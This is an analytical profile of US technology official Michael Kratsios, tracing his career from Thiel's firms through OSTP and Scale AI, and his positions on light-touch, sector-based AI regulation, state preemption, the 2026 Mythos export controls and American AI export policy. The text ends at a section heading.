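# Michael Kratsios: US Chief Technology Officer and Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

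## From Thiel Capital to director of the White House science office, 2010 to 2025

Michael Kratsios, born in 1986, is an American technology policy official. Since March 2025 he has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science and technology work across federal agencies. He was US Chief Technology Officer (CTO), a senior post in the same office, from August 2019 to January 2021, during the first Trump administration. Between the two posts he was an executive at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. In both administrations he has argued for few new rules on AI and for American leadership in it, and more recently for a different way of funding research. His degree is in politics, and much of the argument over his 2025 appointment was about that and his ties to the investor Peter Thiel and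 to Scale.

### What the office can and cannot do

OSTP has little direct power. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier arrangements for science advice in the White House. Under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* section and the one that follows it, the director advises the president on scientific and technical questions, evaluates the federal research effort, helps the budget office review agencies' proposed research spending, and helps the president coordinate their programmes. None of these duties allows the director to write rules for companies or set another agency's budget.

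Most of the office's influence comes through the budget process. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) describes that process for Congress. Each year OSTP asks agencies for their research priorities, then writes a memo with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Agencies draft their budgets using the memo and advice from OSTP staff. OSTP does not review the finished proposals before they go to OMB, but it then helps OMB check them against the administration's priorities. The president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices, and Congress decides what to fund.

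In the latest memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought (2026) asked agencies to move money towards foundational research, above all in the physical sciences and engineering. They also told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, as a central priority. An agency that wants to expand later-stage development significantly should explain why the work would not happen without federal money. This puts real pressure on officials who will soon have to bargain with OMB. But the instructions apply only "as appropriate", and McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the previous year's memo would not directly influence federal spending.

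The CTO has even less formal authority. The president may appoint up to four associate directors of OSTP, with the Senate's consent, and may designate one of them as CTO. Associate directors do whatever the director prescribes, so the scope of the CTO's job depends largely on the director and the president.

Kratsios now holds a second title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which does not require a Senate vote. Blevins notes that the title can bring extra status and access to the president, and that its holder manages the council through which agencies coordinate science policy. The OSTP director in Trump's first term, whom Kratsios worked under as CTO, did not have this title, so Kratsios's position is formally stronger.

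### From Thiel's firms to the Pentagon

Kratsios grew up in South Carolina and graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics, writing his senior thesis on economics and voting in Greece. According to the questionnaire he completed for the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, he worked briefly as an analyst at Barclays and then at Lyford Group International before joining Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, in 2010. Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, was an early backer of Trump's 2016 campaign.

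At Thiel's investment firms, Kratsios mostly ran operations. He was Clarium's chief compliance officer from 2011 and took the same role at Thiel Capital and Thiel Macro in 2012. He was Clarium's chief financial officer in 2014 and 2015. From 2014 to 2017 he was also a principal at Thiel Capital and Thiel's chief of staff.

After the 2016 election, Thiel hired Kratsios to work on the presidential transition, and in March 2017 Kratsios became deputy CTO. Almost everyone else in the CTO's office had left. OSTP shrank from 135 people to 45 by November 2017 and had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. At 30, Kratsios was the office's only political appointee and in practice its leading voice on policy, although one administration official described a "triumvirate" in which he ran the office with two colleagues, Ted Wackler and Rachael Leonard. In August 2017 Kratsios, still a deputy,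 issued the research priorities memo with Mick Mulvaney, then the OMB director.

Trump nominated him as CTO in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously on August 1, according to his official first-term White House biography. His portfolio included quantum computing, 5G, drones, rural broadband and, from 2020, a consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers time on supercomputers. In July 2020 he also became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, while remaining CTO. For six months he oversaw organisations such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and a research budget of about $60 billion, compared with OSTP's own appropriation of $5.5 million that year.

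### "The future move overseas": AI policy in the first term

Kratsios set out the administration's position on AI before it had a formal policy. On May 10, 2018, the White House hosted companies including Google, Facebook, Goldman Sachs and Boeing, and Kratsios promised them the greatest possible latitude to develop AI, according to Bloomberg's *White House Tells Google, Goldman It Won't Rush to Regulate AI* (2018). He argued that government had not regulated the telephone before Bell's first call, or flight before the Wright brothers took off, and that barriers would not stop the technology but would make "the future move overseas."

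The first reason is weaker than it seems. Congress began regulating civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after the first flight at Kitty Hawk, so the history supports waiting only until a technology exists and people are using it. By 2018 people were already using a good deal of AI. The second reason is the one Kratsios has kept using, and it depends on an empirical claim about how much rules drive companies abroad. Quartz's *The US plan for AI is to let Google, Facebook, and Amazon* made a different complaint, that Kratsios had offered little in the way of a government framework at the meeting while other countries were putting large public sums into AI.

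The American AI Initiative, an executive order that Trump signed in February 2019, partly filled the gap. Braswell (2025), in *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*, counts drafting it among Kratsios's biggest projects. The order directed agencies to open more federal data and computer models to AI researchers, and the government's standards institute to plan how federal experts would help write technical standards for AI. It also required OMB guidance on how agencies should regulate AI, which OMB did not issue until November 2020.

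Abroad, the same officials agreed to general principles. OSTP led the American delegations to the G7 technology ministers' meetings of 2017 and 2018 and negotiated the 2018 ministers' statement on AI, according to a White House fact sheet. In May 2019 Kratsios spoke at the Paris ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, as it adopted principles for AI. These call for systems that respect human rights and democratic values and that are transparent, safe and accountable. Kratsios later told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had helped shape them. The principles are not binding, which is presumably why an administration so wary of regulation could support them.

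In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper proposing legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and Kratsios criticized the plan that same month. The White House had already published a draft of its own alternative.

### How the 2020 guidance worked

The final version, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), is an OMB memo to every agency head. The executive order gave the coordinating role to the OSTP director rather than to the CTO. Kratsios nonetheless claims on his résumé to have issued "the world's first AI regulatory guidance".

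The memo covers AI that companies and others outside the federal government develop and use. It sets out ten principles, including public participation, scientific integrity, flexibility, non-discrimination, transparency and safety. Most restate principles that American agencies are already supposed to follow when they regulate. The memo is distinctive because Vought put the burden of proof on agencies that want to regulate. They "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and should consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. They should also compare the risks of an AI system with the risks of whatever it replaces. If the system reduces risk overall, the rules "presumably should permit that application".

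Agencies could also, in some circumstances, use their powers against state laws that were inconsistent or burdensome enough to prevent a national market. They were to consider not acting where a single national standard was not essential.

Medical software makes a good example, because the approach depends on sector-specific regulation, in which the agency already responsible for a field handles AI within it. Suppose a company sells software that reads hospital scans and moves suspected emergencies to the front of the radiologist's queue. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wonders whether to write a new rule for such products. Under the guidance it would have to work through roughly the following:

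- **The problem.** What exactly needs fixing, and do existing federal, state or local rules already deal with it? Many devices already go through a process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **The comparison.** Say that without the software 40 patients in every 10,000 get an urgent diagnosis too late, and that with it 25 do, including 5 whom the software itself wrongly sent to the back of the queue. (The numbers are invented.) A precautionary regulator might fix on the 5 new errors. The guidance directs attention to the fall from 40 to 25, though the agency should also consider that the kind of error has changed.
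- **The options.** The FDA could do nothing, publish advice, run a pilot with exemptions from existing rules, rely on industry standards, or regulate. For each regulatory option it should estimate costs and benefits, in physical units such as late diagnoses avoided as well as in dollars. It should also ask who bears the costs, and whether the software works worse for some groups of patients.
- **The safeguards.** The higher the risk, the more the agency should consider backup systems and how hospitals would detect and correct a failure.

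If the FDA still wanted a rule, it would publish a draft for comment, and a White House review office would examine any rule it considered significant.

Separately, each agency with relevant regulatory powers had to file a plan by May 17, 2021. The template covered laws that specifically authorize the agency to regulate AI, information it already collects on AI, priority uses, existing rules that hold AI back, and any regulations in preparation. For the scanning software, the health department might have listed triage as a priority use and 510(k) clearance as a barrier.

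A similar dispute was under way. MedCity News (2021) reported that in January 2021 the health department proposed exempting several kinds of medical AI from clearance, including triage software for scans and software that flags suspected cancers. The department cited the cost of clearance and a lack of reported adverse events. Meanwhile, the FDA, which is part of that department, had published its own five-part action plan for overseeing such products. Both of the department's reasons are relevant under the guidance, but they fall far short of the full comparison in the example, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody noticed the errors.

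Reactions to the memo were mixed. Brookings' December 2020 commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope sensible, but saw "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on regulation. The law firm Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* described a relatively light-touch approach that left the planning to the next administration. Agencies' plans were due four months after Trump left office, and by late 2022 roughly 88 percent of the agencies likely to be covered had not published one. The first-term policy therefore set out a method for deciding when to regulate AI but was never really tested, leaving very little evidence of what happens when agencies use it.

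### Scale AI

Kratsios joined Scale AI in March 2021, two months after leaving government. Scale mainly labels and curates data. Training an AI model to recognise pedestrians takes many images in which someone has marked them, and a chatbot's developers need people to write and grade sample answers. Scale organises this work and sells the results. Its customers have included Google, Meta, OpenAI, General Motors and the US military, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks officials' industry ties.

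As managing director of Scale, Kratsios led strategy and global affairs and oversaw sales to companies and governments, expansion abroad and dealings with policymakers, according to his résumé. Investors valued the company at nearly $14 billion in May 2024. Braswell notes that it had faced controversy over its labour practices. Kratsios disclosed to the Senate Commerce Committee that he was a defendant in a proposed class action of December 2024, in which workers brought California labour claims against a former employer over their status as independent contractors. He did not name the employer on the disclosure form.

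Kratsios continued to argue about the threat from China while he was out of government. In a December 2023 panel discussion that Braswell quotes, he said the Chinese Communist Party would not stop trying to dominate the world with technology. He said it would use AI for authoritarian ends and export it to undecided countries, and that "America must win".

### The dispute over the 2025 nomination

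By November 2024 Kratsios was running technology policy for Trump's second transition. On December 22 Trump announced that he had chosen him as OSTP director. Kratsios became assistant to the president on inauguration day, since that post needed no Senate vote, and his nomination as director went to the Senate two days later.

Some objected to his nomination because he was not a scientist. He was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate, and some experts thought he had too little relevant experience. The law requires the Senate's consent but not a scientific background, though the director's main statutory duty is to advise on "scientific, engineering, and technological aspects" of national issues. An adviser who has never done research may find it harder to judge whether an agency's scientists are right, including when their findings are inconvenient.

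The case for Kratsios rested on his experience in government. In his answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he cited four years leading OSTP's technology work, his experience with the Pentagon research budget, and his part in doubling federal research funding for AI and quantum technology. He added that his time at Scale would help him bridge government and industry when companies were doing much of the innovation. This is a good argument for AI policy, where he plainly knew how government worked better than most scientists would, but a weaker one for biology or climate research, where he would have to rely on his staff. He seems to have accepted this, since one of the three main challenges he named for OSTP was hiring people who could supply "independent, expert judgment".

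The other objection concerned whose interests he would serve. The Revolving Door Project points to his years with Thiel and Scale, and to Scale's federal business. It puts Scale's lobbying at about $3.2 million from 2021 to 2024, much of it on the annual defence bill, and counts seven Pentagon contracts worth $12.3 million in the second Trump administration. Those contracts are small for a company of Scale's size, and the group offers no evidence that Kratsios was involved in them. A remaining worry, which is harder to check, is that someone who has spent a career among technology investors and AI executives may come to equate their interests with the country's, even without doing them any improper favours.

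Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that he held shares and options in Scale, along with bitcoin and ether, and would sell all of them if confirmed. He also said he would recuse himself from certain decisions involving his former employers and affiliations, as his ethics agreement required. With the approval of government ethics officials, he kept his retirement accounts with Thiel Capital and Scale, and neither firm still contributes to them.

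The form gives his last day at Scale as January 17, 2024 in one part and the year as 2025 in others. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, since 2025 fits much better with his statement that he had worked there for the past four years. When asked to describe any activity in the past decade aimed at influencing legislation or public policy, he answered "None", although the attached résumé lists "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers" at Scale. Some of those engagements may just have been sales work.

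None of this seriously threatened the nomination. Kratsios appeared before the committee on February 25, 2025, and it approved him by 24 votes to 4 on March 12. The full Senate, which had backed him unanimously in 2019, confirmed him on March 25 by 74 to 25. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 21 of the votes in favour came from outside the president's party.

The next day Trump sent him a public letter modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, the engineer whose reply laid the foundations of postwar American science funding. Trump gave Kratsios three tasks: to keep the United States the unrivalled leader in critical technologies such as AI, quantum computing and nuclear power; to revitalise American science, partly by cutting researchers' administrative burden; and to ensure that scientific progress fed economic growth and improved the lives of all Americans. The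 first task led within four months to the AI Action Plan, the administration's national AI strategy, and the second led to a 2026 report on federal science.

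## Regulating AI at home: the case for light rules and its test in 2026

The AI Action Plan is based on a view of regulation that Kratsios has held in some form since 2018. He explained it most clearly in May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, an interview with the CNBC correspondent Julia Boorstin. By then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was withholding a model called Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Within weeks the administration was deciding who could use it.

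### The argument for regulating uses

Kratsios argues that a single law for AI "ultimately kind of falls apart". AI is used in products that have little else in common, and a rule strict enough for a cancer test would be far too strict for a spelling checker. He cites the European Union, whose attempt at a single law, he said, had not gone very well. This is a little unfair to the EU's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and few or none on most others. The EU also regulates by use, so the disagreement is about whether its extra layer of AI law, on top of the rules for each sector, is worth the added burden.

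Kratsios would instead leave each use to its existing regulator, as the 2020 guidance did. Two of his examples are easy cases because each involves a product with a maker and an agency with long experience of the harm it might do. An AI medical diagnostic goes to the FDA, which already reviews such products. A commercial drone goes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to know whether an aircraft will stay clear of others and land safely, regardless of who or what is flying it.

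The approach depends on agencies that understand AI, and Kratsios expects them to build that capacity. He wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop the methods that every sector would use to measure its models. But at a House hearing on January 14, 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said that NIST had fired more than 400 people (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026). Kratsios replied that he did not know about those particular firings, and that agencies should field the team that best suits their goals.

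Some uses also concern more than one agency. Kratsios gave the House the example of a drone on a farm, which involves the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture. He sees OSTP's job as bringing those agencies together.

The third example at the Milken Institute was a crime committed with a chatbot. Kratsios would look first at existing law, and only then ask what to add. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails to pensioners commits wire fraud, just as if they had written the emails themselves, so prosecutors don't need an AI statute to charge them.

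This approach works well when there is a culprit and punishment after the fact is enough. A harder case came up at the January hearing. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been generating sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Kratsios said that misuse called for accountability rather than blanket restrictions on the technology, and pointed to the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing such images. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted xAI to build in a safeguard to stop people from making them. This would shift much of the responsibility, which Kratsios's principle places mostly on users, to the company, which can prevent thousands of offences at once.

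General-purpose chatbots also complicate the medical example. Kratsios said the FDA would regulate a language model applied to a health issue, but the FDA's authority over a device depends largely on its maker's intended use. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosing rashes therefore has to deal with the FDA, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot mostly does not, even if far more people ask it about rashes.

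Finally, Kratsios argues that a trillion-dollar company can hire lawyers to comply with 50 different state AI laws, but a startup can't. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year in each state, the total of $2.5 million would be trivial for Google but might be a startup's entire budget.

That argument is sound up to a point. States can exempt small firms, and California's 2025 law on frontier models reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument also supports uniform rules rather than light ones, since a strict federal law would remove the patchwork just as well as a permissive one. OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption in 2025, so the largest firms evidently don't think the patchwork helps them much.

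### From the Action Plan to the fight over state laws

In January 2025 Trump gave Kratsios, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI strategy. The government collected more than 10,000 public comments and published the plan that July, with over 90 recommended actions. Boorstin called Kratsios an architect of the plan. That seems fair, but three officials were responsible for it, so it is hard to tell which proposals were his.

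The plan has three parts. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, openly available models, and the use of AI in government and industry. The second covers infrastructure, mainly faster permits for data centres and more electricity to run them. The third, on international policy, combines exports of American AI with controls on what rivals can buy. The plan also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but says the government does not want to interfere with prudent state laws.

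Kratsios's office carried out one of the deregulatory items itself. In September 2025 OSTP asked companies and the public to identify federal rules that needlessly hold AI back, especially rules written on the assumption that a human operates the system. It did not ask about harms that no rule covers. That same month Kratsios told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that a patchwork of state rules was bad for innovation and that he wanted to work with Congress on it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the full committee, introduced a bill that day that would let AI companies apply through OSTP for temporary waivers from federal rules, giving the office a regulatory role it has never had.

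In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to curb those laws by executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money. The commerce secretary was to identify the offending laws in consultation with Kratsios, and Kratsios and Sacks were to draft a national law for Congress.

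Democrats attacked this order at the January hearing, and Lofgren called it unconstitutional. She did not defend every state law, and noted that California's governor had vetoed one bill for going too far, but she objected to overriding the states "while here in Congress, we do nothing to pass legislation ourselves". In reply to the Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, Kratsios repeated the argument about startups and said the order called for legislation that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. His answer gives a reason to prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but it doesn't address Lofgren's question of why states should hold back before that law exists.

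Representative Luz Rivas called the policy a "handout to billionaire tech bros" and said the government should learn from states such as California instead of withholding their money. She left no time for a reply. Don Beyer asked which part of the Constitution allowed the director of OSTP to overrule state legislatures. Kratsios said, correctly, that the decision belonged to the commerce secretary. Asked whether he would have a say in the criteria, he said the process was still "to be determined".

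Beyer had listed some laws he thought worth keeping: Colorado's on discrimination by AI in hiring, California's on transparency, New York's on telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, and Florida's on apps that make sexual images. Only Florida's has an obvious claim to the child-safety exemption. By June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law.

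The White House published its legislative proposal in March 2026. Besides preempting state laws, it would require technology companies to give parents tools to control what their children see, whom they interact with and how an AI system behaves towards them. So Kratsios accepts some rules that apply across sectors, where he thinks the public needs them to trust the technology. He hoped Congress would act within the year. A bipartisan draft in June proposed to preempt certain state laws temporarily, but in October there was still no new statute.

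### Mythos and the limits of sector regulation

In January Kratsios had not seemed very worried about the most capable models. He told the House there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models", because most businesses would use smaller models adapted to their own work. When Representative George Whitesides asked about AI systems that improve themselves, Kratsios favoured funding research on the problem but said regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

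Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In May Kratsios told Boorstin that the cyber risk "obviously is here now", that later models might be good at biological or nuclear threats, and that the government had to be able to test for all of these. The Action Plan had already recommended such tests, so this was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. Whitesides had asked him about something more speculative, so Mythos does not refute that answer. But it shows how quickly a hypothetical harm may become a current one, which makes a policy of waiting for proof harder to defend.

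It also exposes a gap in the sector-specific approach. A diagnostic or a drone has a chosen use, which determines the agency that regulates it, but Mythos can find flaws in almost any software. Health and bank regulators can tell hospitals and banks to patch their systems, but neither has authority over the model, and attackers can target whichever sector is slowest to patch. The danger begins when the wrong people get access to the model, before there is a particular use to regulate.

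Sector rules work better against some other dangers. The Action Plan would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs the materials, so a rule for suppliers helps prevent misuse regardless of which model gave the instructions, even a foreign one beyond the reach of American regulators. Cyberattacks have no comparable bottleneck, since the attacker needs little more than a computer.

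Obernolte suggested a way to combine the two approaches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within NIST, would evaluate models once and give every sector regulator the results. In January Kratsios responded by stressing the centre's work on standards. His position in May was closer to Obernolte's, but he did not explain what should happen when a model fails a test, beyond saying that the government should be able to "respond accordingly". No agency had a clear statutory power to refuse a general-purpose model the way the FDA can refuse to approve a diagnostic.

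### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The administration first settled on voluntary measures, after some dispute. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), writes that Trump rejected a draft order on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because Sacks, who had already left his White House post, raised concerns. The Next Web described the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, but according to Tech Policy Press, both the draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing, even though some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI".

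Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. It works as follows:

- Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold for concern.
- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models".
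- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". (Many accounts describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come later.)
- The government and the developer together choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems early.

Kratsios has a secondary role in this. He had told Boorstin that the national cyber director was running the response to Mythos. The agencies must consult him, as assistant to the president for science and technology, when they design the test and the framework, and the NSA director must consult him on which models to designate. The order does not show what he advised. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, not the biological and nuclear risks he had raised a month earlier.

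Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary measures and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get approval before foreign nationals could use either model. Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. On June 26 Lutnick announced that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for companies and agencies to use Mythos, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, and both models were available again by July 1. The reporting attributes these decisions to Lutnick and describes no role for Kratsios.

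The legal basis was thin. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the export category that would have covered a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. Kratsios had called that rule "disastrous" at the January hearing. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the action against Anthropic "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

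In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the sequence of government actions amounts to licensing, though he concedes that no single step does and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration approved in July. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Conner argues that a company which has watched a rival lose its product will treat a request as an order, and that secrecy would let a president favour friends and punish enemies. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court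 review.

The administration denies it. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats this and adds that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Just Security notes that the order could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without authority from Congress.

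The denial is accurate about the order, but something other than the order stopped Anthropic. Conner's account fits the companies' behaviour better, though he is inferring OpenAI's motives from the timing, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful with a powerful model. A clearer test would be a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway, but there is no known example. In one respect the arrangement is worse than ordinary licensing, where an applicant can usually read the standard it has to meet and appeal if it fails. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

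### The industry accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would largely police itself. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), outside auditors would examine the companies and report to their boards, and officials believe securities law would then give directors strong reasons to act on the findings. This may work for risks that could sharply lower a company's share price. It is less convincing for harms that fall mainly on other people, and it depends on what the auditors get to see.

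On October 4 Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither list includes Kratsios, and accounts of the September accord give him no role in it. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

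His absence is striking because his office exists to coordinate technology policy, but it was typical of 2026. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" over eight months of that year. Kratsios may well have advised in private, but the public decisions about frontier models came from Wiles, Lutnick and the security agencies.

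His ideas have lasted better. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation would soon be out of date, and that the task force, which has 120 days to do its work, might divide AI regulation among different agencies. That would be close to what Kratsios has argued for all along. Someone would still have to decide whether a model like Mythos is safe to release. In October the Commerce Department was doing that job, under a framework the public could not read.

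## American dominance in AI: exports, China and the United Nations

Kratsios measures American dominance in AI by how many people, companies and governments use American technology. He made a related argument about telephone networks before the AI boom. In November 2019, as CTO, he argued at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services wherever they operate, so European governments should keep the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of their 5G networks. But a government that took this advice would probably have bought from Sweden's Ericsson or Finland's Nokia, because no American company sold a complete alternative, whereas in AI the United States has its own products to offer.

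### Promotion and protection

Three weeks after the Senate confirmed him in 2025, Kratsios set out a general strategy for critical technologies in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025). He criticised the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight controls on a small set of sensitive technologies. He said the government had a duty to promote American technology, not only to protect its lead.

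To promote it, the government should spend research money more creatively, for example on prizes or promises to buy products that don't exist yet. It should also remove rules that hold innovators back, use American products itself, and help companies export them.

Protection means guarding intellectual property and research from theft, and keeping China out of the infrastructure and supply chains of the United States and its allies. It also means "strict and simple export controls" and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

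Promoting exports can conflict with protecting American technology, since a chip sold abroad may end up helping a rival. Checks strict enough to stop a data centre in Southeast Asia from renting its chips to a Chinese developer also slow the sale and may prevent it. The administration has not always chosen protection. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are powerful though not its best, to approved customers in China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Trump's decision is still hard to reconcile with Kratsios's demand in Austin that America "stop helping a rival catch up".

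In May 2026 Kratsios told Boorstin at the Milken Institute that winning the AI race meant "adoption, adoption, adoption" by the American government, industry and consumers, and by the rest of the world. Measuring adoption has one advantage over ranking countries by their best model, since a lead on a benchmark may last only a few months. But Kratsios gave no target or date. In India that February he had said that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States, so by some versions of this standard America had already won. The standard also counts all use equally, whether or not it is beneficial.

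### How the exports programme works

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out. It offers other countries the American AI stack as a package: chips and servers, cloud services and networking, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as medicine or farming. Groups of companies put the packages together and tell the Commerce Department which countries they want to sell to, who would build and run the data centres, and what federal help they want. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting several other officials, including Kratsios as OSTP director.

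Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted software to read chest X-rays. An American group might offer a data centre with Nvidia chips, a model tuned on Kenyan scans, and a ready-to-use application for hospitals. The US government could support the sale with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance or technical advice. The group would still need any export licences required for the chips.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order's objective as global adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, so the programme is about more than sales. A country that builds its hospitals' systems around American technical standards will find it easier to buy American technology again.

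Kratsios announced further help at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A National Champions Initiative would integrate partner countries' companies into the American AI stack. The Export-Import Bank, three other American agencies and a new World Bank fund had started programmes to help developing countries pay for AI. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers with technical skills to help put applications into use.

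There was less progress in signing deals. In October 2025 the United States signed technology memorandums with Japan and South Korea that included cooperation on AI exports, but these were agreements between governments rather than purchases. More than nine months after Trump's order, Kratsios told Boorstin that there would be "a lot more to talk about in the months ahead".

### Can a country buy sovereignty?

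Many governments worry that importing AI will leave them dependent on a foreign power. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) replied that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology to benefit one's own people. He argued that no country can build the whole AI stack alone, and that any country that tries will fall behind. Countries should buy the best parts now, he said, while their own companies develop theirs. American firms would build infrastructure for the buyer to own, local developers could adapt open models to local languages, and encryption would keep sensitive data under the country's control.

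Kratsios is right that self-sufficiency is a poor test of sovereignty. Even the United States fails it, because it relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. A better test is what happens to a country when its supplier changes its mind. In CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), Pablo Chavez argues that partners decide how their systems work and what rules govern them, but that the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

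An example came within four months, when the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to withdraw its models. Foreign companies that had built services on Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks. American companies did too, but they could complain to their own representatives in Congress.

The objection is weaker for open models, because nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. But the country would still need new chips as the old ones wore out, and the most capable American models are not open. A country that buys the American stack can therefore have a good deal of control over its data and everyday use, but much less over future supply.

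Kratsios has also described the aim in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In New Delhi he said that America was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", but in May he told Boorstin that the goal was to make countries in the Global South "actually reliant on the American tech stack". Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, had already warned the Security Council about "technological dependency syndrome" in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on "Artificial intelligence and international peace and security"*. Kratsios's best defense is that a poor country's realistic alternative may be to depend on China or go without AI. That defense weakens as Chinese companies release good models that anyone can download and run.

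### The distillation memo and China's reply

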